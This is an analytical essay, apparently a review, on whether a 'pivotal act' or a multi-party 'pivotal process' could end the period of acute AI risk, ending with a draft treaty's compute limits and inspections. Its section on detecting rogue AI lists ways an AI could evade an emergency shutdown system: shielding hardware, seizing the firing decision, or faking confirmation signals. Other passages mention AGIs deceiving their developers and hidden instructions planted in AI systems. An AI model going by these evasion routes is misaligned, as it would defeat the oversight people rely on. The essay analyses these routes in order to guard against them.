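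Yudkowsky is scornful of such proposals. His example is having GPT-4 argue on Twitter so that the public reasons better, which he says "will be cool" but won't stop a rival laboratory six months later. That example is easy to dismiss, but Christiano's own list of points where the two agree offers stronger support for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano thinks there may be no consensus about the risk until AI systems are already dangerous, and that even with a consensus the world might well respond totally unproductively. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at 50%, and COVID lowered his confidence. If governments lack competence or will, better evidence may not give them either.

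The same doubt applies to Ngo's side of the argument. He was confident that better options would appear as people learned more about AI, but he couldn't yet describe one. He ended the conversation about nuclear weapons by saying that he needed to come up with concrete governance plans. It would be unfair to hold this against him too much, since Yudkowsky wouldn't describe his own preferred act either.

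A comment under Herd's post suggests that people may be overestimating how much power is needed, because preventing any other AGI from gaining control of the world for the foreseeable future might be much easier than gaining control of it forever. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a weak AI be unable to do the easier task, so evidence about how hard it is to run the whole world doesn't support his argument.

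### Superhuman in one field

The most direct way to challenge the claim that a powerful system can't be passively safe is to find one that excels at its job but is inept at anything dangerous. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent hours on this in the first conversation. Ngo proposed using AI to do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the worst places to start, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He thought anyone who could run such a system safely should first use that skill for a less dangerous pivotal act.

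Ngo then suggested a system trained only to prove theorems, much like the confined proof-writing AI that Yudkowsky had judged safe but not pivotal. He thought it could become far better than people at proofs without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded that such a system might be enough if aliens promised humanity an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. A shallow system might find the proof by memorising a vast number of proof patterns and searching very deeply among them, without understanding mathematics as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

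So Yudkowsky accepts that an AI might be superhuman in one field and still be much less dangerous than a general one. He objects that no such field seems to contain a pivotal act. How dangerous the AI must be therefore depends on how powerful it must be to do the chosen task.

Science is a more promising field than pure mathematics because scientific results can change the world. It is also more dangerous, for three reasons that Yudkowsky and Ngo worked out together. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. A scientific AI also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And if it designs experiments, it is already planning actions for their consequences. An AI that only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would avoid such planning. Yudkowsky called that a real reduction in danger, but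 he knew of no pivotal act that used only that ability.

Ngo argued more broadly that people are a poor guide to how such an AI would behave. Evolution shaped us to compete for power and hardly at all to do science, so an AI trained on science might learn to do it without learning to seek power. It might also lack other abilities that a takeover requires. For example, an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days could reason superbly and still lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky thought that limits on memory were a sensible precaution but not enough for safety, even together with similar measures. An AI's abilities may extend beyond the limits that developers set in training. His example was Transformer-XL, a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

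In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky applied the idea to the hard engineering problem of inventing molecular nanotechnology. Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a very small part of such work, because it can't come up with the new concepts that the rest would need. Yudkowsky agreed and added that it has no machinery for inventing or using such concepts. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find ever cleverer ways of using narrow systems, such as training another one to make up for a shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few examples to train the first system, there are also too few to train one that produces more. Even so, he couldn't absolutely rule out an AI that does science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he would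 be astonished to see it.

Christiano thinks the picture of a lone inventor is wrong. He expects early AIs to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, at first alongside many people, so no single system would need to have practised the whole job. He also expects AI to be better at research than at manipulating people, or at least no worse, because developers will train it mainly for research and build tools to help it. He thinks people could check much of its work, because in nearly every field verifying a good idea is far easier than having one.

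One commenter on Christiano's post partly answers this with a reading of Yudkowsky's argument about practice. On this reading, a system that learns only from weak tasks either stays too weak for the large job or picks up general intelligence along the way and becomes deadly when somebody sets it to work on that job. Dividing the work among many systems doesn't obviously escape this dilemma, though it's unclear where the general intelligence would then be. Yudkowsky also thinks that checking an AI's work may not be safe, because an AI much smarter than people could probably do harm just by producing outputs that they read. That would be a serious problem with a superintelligence, but the argument is much less convincing for an AI slightly better than the people checking it, which is the kind Christiano mostly discusses.

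In 2022, another commenter under the same post expected language models to remain fairly safe but to change the world too little to stop anyone from building more agent-like systems. Developers have since blurred the distinction between language models and agents by using reinforcement learning to train language models to act as agents.

### Which premises carry the weight

Yudkowsky's argument works as long as rivals catch up before anyone finds another way to stop them or to make their AIs harmless, even if they take longer than the two years he suggests. Fifteen years would give people more time to look, but the conclusion is the same if they find nothing. The need to stop rivals rests largely on attack being easier than defence and on AI improving quickly, both of which are open questions.

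The argument depends mostly on its premises about power and danger, which must both be true. Let *P* be the level of ability an AI needs to end the acute risk period by a given act, and *D* the level at which weakness no longer keeps it safe. The claim that there are no weak pivotal acts means that *P* is greater than *D* for every possible act, so a single act with *P* below *D* would refute it. Neither level is a fixed fact about intelligence, although Yudkowsky's argument is easiest to follow if one pictures them that way. Willing governments and controllable hardware lower *P*, and training on narrow tasks may raise *D*.

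Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the conversations, and after the one about nanotechnology and nuclear weapons he identified nearly the same two disagreements. One was whether AIs acquire a deep, general kind of ability that quickly makes them dangerous. The other was how easily people could end the acute risk period with politics or with AIs that aren't dangerous. Yudkowsky's view of the first depends on a theory of intelligence that he says he has had little success explaining. One commenter who had debated him thought he would have found these ideas easier to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence.

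That is a fair complaint about his certainty, but critics haven't produced a weak pivotal act either. Some have only renamed what they are looking for. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves the system's form open, but still holds that running it would take a sufficiently capable aligned AI. On present evidence, it would be unwise to plan on finding a pivotal act that a passively safe AI can perform, and equally unwise to conclude from this that only a superintelligence could perform one. A wide range of systems between the two are dangerous to some degree, and Yudkowsky's argument gives very little indication of how dangerous each would be.

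## What follows from planning to act alone

Some people who have given up on weak pivotal acts think instead that the first developer to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published a case against this plan in 2022. He had heard dozens of people argue for it. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen said when pressed that they were serious.

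Critch uses "force" to mean methods that violate private property or the norms of public communication, or threaten to. A developer might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anybody. It might flood the media with AI-generated campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to stop "or else". Critch's objections apply only to such acts, so they don't count against Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers, provided the uploads leave competitors alone.

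### What the intention does before anybody acts

Critch first considers an organisation that intends to carry out a pivotal act but is still years away from doing so. It has to hire people who will accept, or at least tolerate, a very adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. He expects this to damage the organisation in three ways.

A team that plans to act alone first damages its relations with outsiders. Staff who expect to overpower neighbouring institutions one day will find it hard to work with them in good faith, and those institutions will notice and keep away. Trust inside the team then breaks down. A feeling of "us against the world" is hard to keep up as a team grows, because people no longer all know each other and some leave for other employers. A new colleague who voices an ordinary outside opinion may seem likely to betray the plan. If the team does get hold of a powerful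 technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down. Critch thinks it would then be hard to stop them from doing something rash that makes extinction more likely.

Critch gives no case studies to support these predictions about how people behave. The prediction of distrust within the organisation is probably the weakest, since armies and intelligence services keep large staffs working on hostile plans for decades (though they have a state's backing). The prediction of rashness is harder to dismiss, because the people judging whether the AI is safe enough to use would have spent years waiting to use it.

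The intention also makes the contest between rivals winner-takes-all, so each company races to keep some control over the future and the chance to try its own ideas about alignment. It frightens the rivals too. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies learn that the one planning to act alone is willing to break into their property. Their employees may even fear for their physical safety, because an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people nearby. Frightened rivals take more risks. The plan can therefore add to the danger it is supposed to end, even if nobody carries it out.

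Carrying out the plan is also dangerous. Invading other people's property is risky whoever does it, and here the planner would be an AGI that might be deceiving its developers or misaligned in a way they don't understand.

### Who has to do the stopping

Critch sets out the argument that he kept hearing as two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
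2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first premise, and he accepts the second if "the group allows" becomes "the world allows". But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises imply only that somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, not that the first developer has to do it or that its AGI has to be the tool. Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. The company could demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible, and the outsiders could then help put regulation in place.

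A defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that nobody else will stop the unsafe projects in time. So Critch has found a gap in the argument but hasn't shown that its conclusion is false. The added premise is a forecast about politics, which Yudkowsky believes and Christiano doubts. Events since 2022 don't settle it, but they aren't very encouraging for Critch. Outsiders have now seen many surprising capabilities, yet Rendall and colleagues find that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, still argue that regulation would make the country lose ground to its competitors.

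Critch wants people to be able to shut down a runaway AI. He supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is developing one recklessly. One example is a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse that people can deploy quickly over a wide area, which would do less damage to everything else than explosives would. However, he opposes having AGI developers build these tools. The equipment might be the same whoever built it, but a company that owned it would be deciding whether its own competitors were too dangerous to continue.

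The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes close to Idea A. It would allow states to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes, but only after all diplomacy has failed, and the attackers should stop once they have clearly removed the threat. According to the draft's notes, similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but this one states them so that everyone understands the incentives and so that the text can specify when force is acceptable, which may help prevent misuse. An airstrike is probably much more violent than a company's secret sabotage, but governments can learn from the treaty what would provoke an airstrike, whereas a company's rivals would not know in advance what would provoke sabotage.

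### Two labs, with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how a rival's plans can make carelessness pay. All the numbers in it are invented.

A lab is competing with one rival and can work carefully or rush. If it works carefully, it wins 40% of the time, and a win carries a 5% risk of disaster. If it rushes, it wins 60% of the time, and a win carries a 20% risk. When the rival wins, the risk is 10% either way. The lab values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a safe victory by the rival at *v*.

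Working carefully is then worth 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9 × *v*, or 0.38 + 0.54*v*. Rushing is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × *v*, or 0.48 + 0.36*v*. Working carefully is better when 0.18*v* is greater than 0.10, or when *v* is above about 0.56.

The overall chance of disaster is 8% if the lab is careful and 16% if it rushes. A lab that cared only about avoiding disaster would set *v* at 1 and be careful. But suppose the rival intends to destroy everybody else's hardware and then run the future on its own theory of alignment. The lab might then set *v* at 0.3, which makes rushing worth 0.59 and being careful worth 0.54. Rushing is then the right choice by the lab's own values, even though it doubles the danger to everyone.

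The rival can make the same calculation. If it also starts to rush, and the risk that comes with its victory rises from 10% to 20% while the odds of winning stay the same, being careful is the better choice for the lab only if *v* is above 0.625. Each side therefore has more reason to rush if the other does.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can skimp on safety to go faster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of caution. More teams and more enmity between them can both make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. A low *v* is a form of enmity. Surprisingly, the danger in the model also increases when teams know more about each other. A lab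 that wants to calm its rivals may therefore do better to be open about what it would do if it won than about how close it is to winning.

A defender of pivotal acts will object that the two-lab calculation assumes the danger is over once any lab wins safely. If the winner leaves everyone else free to continue, a third lab may cause the disaster a year later. A lab that believes this will see little value in a win by a rival that plans to leave others alone, and might even prefer a competent rival that would shut everybody down. Critch's point about racing therefore assumes that labs fear a rival's power more than its restraint, which seems a safe assumption for most companies.

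### A survey at DeepMind and a reply to Critch

Members of DeepMind's alignment team took a view close to Critch's in the same year. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the claim that a pivotal act is necessary is among those the eight respondents rejected most. They thought the acute risk period has to end, but they disliked the assumption that a small number of actors would end it through one discrete, unilateral action.

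Their individual comments varied. One mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but thought that "act" sounded like a single fast move, when a strategy that people can understand and carry out at human speed would probably be enough. Another thought that humans could end the period of acute risk without an AGI. The respondent who disagreed most strongly reversed Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny group responsible for saving the world. This respondent expected a tiny group to want to build a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority would prefer many limited systems that still produce a lot of wealth. The job would then be to help the majority get its way.

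In the discussion that followed, one of the team said that most of them thought such an act was unlikely to be necessary, and that they also objected to the framing for reasons like Critch's. This supports his claim that the leading companies weren't planning such acts, at least for one part of one company. But eight people are a small sample, they spoke only for themselves, and some had evidently read Critch, so their views aren't independent confirmation.

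A defender of pivotal acts replied to Critch, and the best part of the reply separates two meanings of "safer". A choice can be safer because it is less likely to *cause* a bad outcome, or because it is less likely to be *followed* by one. By blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, the American drug regulator prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful lab that renounces force is less likely to cause the world's destruction, but the overall risk doesn't fall. The defender expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI's invention unless something intervened, and expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Any extra hurdle would then make the careful projects too late or lead them to cut corners to catch up.

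How persuasive this argument is depends mostly on what one expects to happen if nobody acts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% should be willing to accept a very risky act to reduce it. For someone who puts it at 10%, the same act could easily be the largest danger, and Critch's worries about racing and fear would be further reasons against it.

The defender also complained that Critch wanted people to shun the whole idea. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, making the subject unmentionable might slightly improve the odds in the other 90% of cases, but it leaves everybody unprepared for the 10%. A team that found at the last minute that it needed such an act would have to improvise, when it could have drawn on decades of careful public argument. Another participant put the chance at 2–5% and thought that people on LessWrong stigmatized gentler proposals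 instead.

The defender is right that people should be able to discuss the option, and Critch's essay discusses it in some detail. He mainly argues against AI companies intending to use it. A university or a government office can study ways of shutting down an AI project without alarming others much, because it has no AGI project of its own to favour. When a leading lab does the same work, its competitors can't tell whether it is only studying the plan or preparing to carry it out.

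### When the rivals are states

A frightened state can race and cut corners as a company can, but it can also attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage before it succeeded. Other states would be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, and it could dictate terms to them if it kept control, so they have a reason to disable the project in either case. A developer that wants to act alone therefore can't reassure foreign governments by solving the alignment problem, because they also fear an AI that stays under its developer's control.

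Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and then try covert sabotage, such as having insiders tamper with the training data. If this failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving the data centre deep underground would be slow and very expensive, and rivals could interfere during construction.

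States have considered striking rivals first before now. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They also recall the slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranks a rival's victory below disaster and so implies a *v* below zero in the two-lab calculation. They worry that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their own AI. By contrast, when the Manhattan Project's scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

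Private companies face this problem too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Whether a state would strike first is much less certain. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of a very wide range of estimates, and work by Burdette and others at the low end. Rendall and his co-authors see several reasons for doubt: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Cuban missiles, and Rendall and colleagues think a strike becomes especially likely if a rival's AIs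 are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. On this account, the risk of attack is fairly low while the plan is only being discussed and highest just before it succeeds.

In *The Three Filters*, Amadori expects worse than strikes on data centres. He is very confident that a superpower about to lose the race would commit open acts of war, such as attacking electricity grids, supporting a coup, or invading. He works for the campaign group ControlAI and presents international coordination as the only way out. But he also calls it a fool's errand to predict exactly how the losing side's officials would react, which makes his confidence hard to share.

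The leading state could promise not to use its advantage against anyone's survival, and Patell and Guest examine how it might make this promise believable. They start from the three things an adversary must think before a preventive war looks sensible: that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to crush its adversaries. If an adversary gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true (these numbers are again invented), it sees a 12.5% chance of being crushed. A promise that halves the last of these chances lowers the total to about 6%, so a partly believable promise could be enough to prevent a war.

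The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, the balance of power will have changed by the time the promise is tested. An aggressive state could behave well for years, wait until nobody could resist it, and then break its word, because the gains would be far larger than any damage to its reputation. Second, intentions change. Governments are replaced, and leaders who sincerely want no domination today may want it once it is within reach. Anyone planning a pivotal act has the further difficulty that they intend to use the advantage against other countries' AI projects, so they can promise only to stop there.

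Mutual deterrence would at least slow both sides down, but it could fail badly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that projects may become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only threat. They consider that situation dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that states should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

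A less dramatic risk is that talk of dominance starts the race. Rendall and his co-authors find little sign that China is currently trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing a race. Critch's point about companies' intentions applies here to countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium, with the size of the winner's advantage as one variable. It finds that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's own interest, though the room for one looks limited at the moment.

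### After a successful act

Suppose that nobody strikes first and a pivotal act against rivals works. To the rivals, it would look like the victory described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). That paper sets out the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. On this view, the winner could stop all other AI programmes by threats or military action, and its dominance would then be permanent.

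In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how nearly all the world's power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. Insiders could plant hidden instructions in the AI systems that run an automated army. Very fast growth could leave most wealth with an even smaller share of people or firms, and a leading company could use brief influence over regulation to make its position last. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that AI used only inside companies may give them intelligence analysis and cyberweapons like a state's, with no voters or courts to check them. A few people with sufficiently advanced AI could also stage a coup without the many human conspirators a traditional coup needs, any of whom might refuse.

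Better alignment doesn't solve this problem, because the more reliably an AI obeys its operators, the more depends on who the operators are.

The team that plans the act also can't count on being the one that carries it out. Amadori expects the developer's own government to take over the project before it is finished. If that government doesn't act, a foreign state may steal the work, or a manipulative person may rise to the top of the company. He is again more certain than his evidence allows, but the incentive he describes is real, because a project that could decide the world's future is worth a great deal to anyone who can seize it. Rendall and his co-authors make a milder version of the point about countries, noting that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

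One reader of the DeepMind survey suggested that any such act should change nothing in politics except what AI safety requires, because people with that much power will be tempted to remake the world to fit their ideology. MIRI had something similar in mind when it separated ending the danger from choosing the long-run future. But a promise to stop there has the weaknesses that Patell and Guest found in promises of restraint between states. The people who make it may not be the ones who have to keep it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for a state to crush its adversaries even if it wanted to. Some of the mechanisms they think might work best depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

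## What a pivotal process is, and whether one could work

If the trouble with a pivotal act comes from one actor planning it alone, an obvious remedy is to share the work. Critch proposed this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the sequel to his case against acting alone. He still thought humanity needed a large change of course to become safe, but he didn't want the whole change to come from a single person, institution or AI system.

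His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. It also gains a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. The same system could result from a pivotal act or a pivotal process. It would be an act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a process if several states and companies each contributed a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory.

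Critch asked readers to assume that the immune system would make the world safe enough, though he admitted that it needed many more details and improvements. This let him ask only whether one builder or many would be better. Several people who replied wanted to discuss the assumption.

### Why many builders might be better

Critch claims that a process is safer and easier than an act. It is safer because it can happen piecemeal, and because labs and armed forces have less to fear from it than from one lab that plans to do everything. Presumably it also leaves time to learn, so that if the first country's emitters keep damaging hospital computers, the second country can wait before using them.

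Critch thinks a pivotal process is easier than a unilateral plan because nobody alarms others by preparing to change the world alone, and no lab has to hire people who think like "villains", a word he takes from the researcher John Wentworth. He concedes that coordination takes a lot of effort, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Critch also accepts Yudkowsky's argument that there are no weak pivotal acts. He concludes that if ending the danger takes a great deal of power, it is unsafe to put all of that power in one place.

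The claim about safety is more convincing than the claim that a process is easier, but it depends on how much time there is. A rogue AI can run on any part of the internet that a half-built immune system doesn't protect yet. The claim about ease is harder to assess, because Critch describes the obstacles a process avoids in much more detail than the ones it adds.

One commenter thought the comparison was irrelevant because an organisation that has an aligned AGI will ask it what to do. The AGI will then persuade the organisation to act alone or not, depending on which is better, so the staff's earlier opinions will hardly matter. Since rivals can foresee this, the commenter didn't expect those opinions to affect the race either. Somebody replied that a process might finish before such an AGI exists, for example if nobody builds an autonomous AGI until people have solved alignment. The commenter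 accepted this but thought a Manhattan Project for alignment was much more likely to succeed than a pivotal process.

The argument works only if the AGI is aligned. It also assumes that rivals believe it is, but rivals who can't check have good reason to keep worrying about the organisation's intentions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky asked Critch what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs had rewritten every system so that nobody could break in, even through flaws in the chips. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked, with some sarcasm, whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and whether the world dictatorship in charge would stay friendly to its citizens.

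Yudkowsky explained that he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening pivotal acts are. A plan sounds less frightening if its author leaves it vague, and nobody can tell whether Critch's proposal is milder until Critch gives the details.

This is a fair criticism of the example. If one country refuses to install the emitters, rogue AIs can run there, and the other countries must either accept that or force it to install them. Dividing the work among many builders doesn't remove the need for force, but it can change who uses it and under what rules. Most people would rather be compelled by a lawful authority than by someone acting alone, even if the demand is the same.

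Another commenter suspected that the disagreement was essentially about the Overton window. On this reading, Critch believes that some route to a pivotal outcome involves nothing outrageous, and Yudkowsky replies that the immune system isn't an example of such a route. The commenter then asked whether every practical route must involve something outrageous.

For example, a commenter with a career in hardware and software systems thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical warheads. If so, the network of emitters would in effect be a network of missiles, and a false alarm would launch a missile. If the rogue AI seemed to be in Russia or China, a US-based system would have to fire into another nuclear power's territory.

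### How to recognise a rogue AI

The same engineer disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether secure systems need superhuman help. Engineers can already build computers that outsiders effectively can't hack. Such a machine runs fixed code from memory that nobody can rewrite remotely, accepts very few kinds of input, and may use three separate computers that vote on every result. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly disturbing neighbouring memory cells. The engineer replied that researchers had reproduced it dozens of times in eight years, but that nobody had reported a real attack using it.

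These machines are secure largely because they ignore almost everything that outsiders send them. A detector of rogue AI can't do that, since it has to read traffic that the rogue AI may have written. To limit the damage, the engineer sketched a design in which many separate machines read the traffic. Each can send only a short, encrypted alert in a fixed format to a central supervisor that has no other connection to the outside. Each also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so that the supervisor can detect a crash. A person reviews every alert before anything fires.

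An attacker who captured one of the reading machines could do little except raise a false alarm or keep quiet. But the detector might fail to recognise a rogue AI even if nothing had been hacked, because it isn't clear what it should look for. Human criminals, intelligence agencies and security researchers also break into computers, and the engineer doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any particular behaviour.

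The person arguing with the engineer agreed, and set out four possibilities for any such detector:

1. It is imprecise and quick to trigger, so it shuts down all computers almost at once.
2. It is imprecise and slow to trigger, so a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
3. It is precise and nobody updates it. Its designers must then have solved a very hard problem for good, without testing it on newer AI.
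4. It is precise because people keep updating it. An attacker can then go after the updates, the people who write them, and everything else in the chain.

The first case requires a very accurate detector. For illustration, if it watched ten billion devices and wrongly flagged only one in a billion each day, it would still raise ten false alarms a day. Human review would stop most of the mistaken shots but slow the response, which moves the detector towards the second case.

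Most people would choose the fourth case, because it is how ordinary security software works. Unlike that software, though, the immune system might not get a second chance after a failure. The commenter listed ways for an AI to survive after detection. It could shield its computers from the pulse or move to a kind of computer that a pulse doesn't affect. It could also take over the decision to fire, or fake the signal that the emitters had fired successfully.

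All four cases are problems for the outcome Critch chose, however many people build it. Having many builders might help a little, since an attacker would have to fool several independently written detectors, but each detector would also add false alarms. It is better to watch for something easier to recognise than a rogue AI, such as thousands of specialised chips in one building. These are hard to mistake for anything else, and inspectors can find them before anyone uses them to train a dangerous system.

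### Why not look only for processes

Another participant in the debate welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to stop looking for acts. He calls himself "Rob B" in the thread, and is almost certainly Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He gave four reasons:

- He guesses that something local, discrete and act-like will be necessary, even if it is less extreme than destroying all GPUs.
- The problem is already so hard, and so few solutions might work, that he doesn't want to rule out any options early.
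- Proposals for processes may come to resemble Rube Goldberg machines, with so many added steps and actors that nobody can see which part saves the world or where the plan might fail.
- The extra actors may lead to design by committee, and to delays that ruin projects which would otherwise have worked.

If the future is saved, Bensinger thought there was roughly a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process would be the reason. His main opponent in the thread had just given planned pivotal acts about the same odds of being the solution. Bensinger suggested that each side publicly treat the other's option as worth evaluating, which was sensible given how little either could prove.

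His third reason holds for only some processes. If a plan has ten parts that must all work, and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. But if a plan has three safeguards that fail independently, and each catches 70% of violations, together they catch about 97%. Adding actors weakens a plan if they all have to succeed, but strengthens it if they back each other up. A real process usually contains both kinds of part, so the number of actors is a poor guide to how fragile it is.

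The most useful objection in the thread was that people should argue about specific outcomes. The standard pivotal act leaves nobody else with the hardware to build an AGI, and it is easy to see why that world is safe. The commenter who raised the objection knew of no equally concrete proposal for a process, and thought the general advantages of processes were moot without one. Critch had offered only what he acknowledged was a placeholder.

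### Trading technical ability for political ability

Pivotal acts and pivotal processes require different abilities. A company that ends the danger alone needs an extremely capable AI that it can trust, but it needs almost no one's agreement. A group of governments that ends the danger by treaty may need no new AI, but it must persuade or compel nearly everyone who could build one. Between these extremes, more political ability means the AI can be less capable, so governments that can inspect data centres don't need an AI that can disable those centres.

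AI tools may make political work easier too, for instance by helping to verify agreements, but they can't supply a government's willingness to sign.

If an AI powerful enough to overpower every rival turns out to be misaligned, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake, whereas the world is usually about as dangerous after treaty talks collapse as it was before. That seems a good reason to try politics first, as long as there is time. But years of fruitless talks use up the time for anything else, and can give governments enough warning to hide their data centres before inspectors arrive.

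MIRI's priorities have moved towards politics. In 2017 it expected an AGI working on limited tasks to develop the technology that would end the acute risk period. By 2024 it was putting policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research, and its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. It still wants people to build smarter-than-human systems once they know how to do so safely.

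MIRI expects the usual political bargaining to turn strong laws into ineffective compromises, so it wants policymakers to understand the danger fully before they start to bargain. It speaks as bluntly as it can for this reason, and says it wants to "shatter" the Overton window. Meanwhile, it asks for something more modest, an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let governments halt dangerous AI development quickly if they decided to.

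A critic who replied to the strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20% and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80%. He also complained that MIRI's arguments were mostly informal and yielded few predictions that anyone could test before the disaster. People who share his estimate may still want an off-switch, because its downsides are small compared with those of a halt, which is much harder to justify to them.

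### The draft agreement

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI, including Barnett and Scher, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the concrete proposal that Critch's debate had lacked. A version without the appendices, which contain the treaty text, appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The proposal is a clear example of a pivotal process. Many states, chip makers, inspectors and intelligence agencies would do different parts of the work of stopping anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

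The United States and China would lead as the initial two members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus. A technical body would run the daily work, subject to their veto. The researchers think these two countries could get nearly all the others to join by offering security and access to AI hardware, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain only a couple of years without worldwide enforcement.

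#### Limits on training

The main limits in the draft agreement concern the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when further training a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

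These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the level at which the ban starts. The researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Ten hidden groups of that size would need only about 73 days if they could work together efficiently, so the draft also bans research into ways of training a model across scattered sites.

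#### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register. Officials would use sales records, electricity data and satellite images to look for undeclared chips. They would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

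At the declared sites, inspectors would check that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

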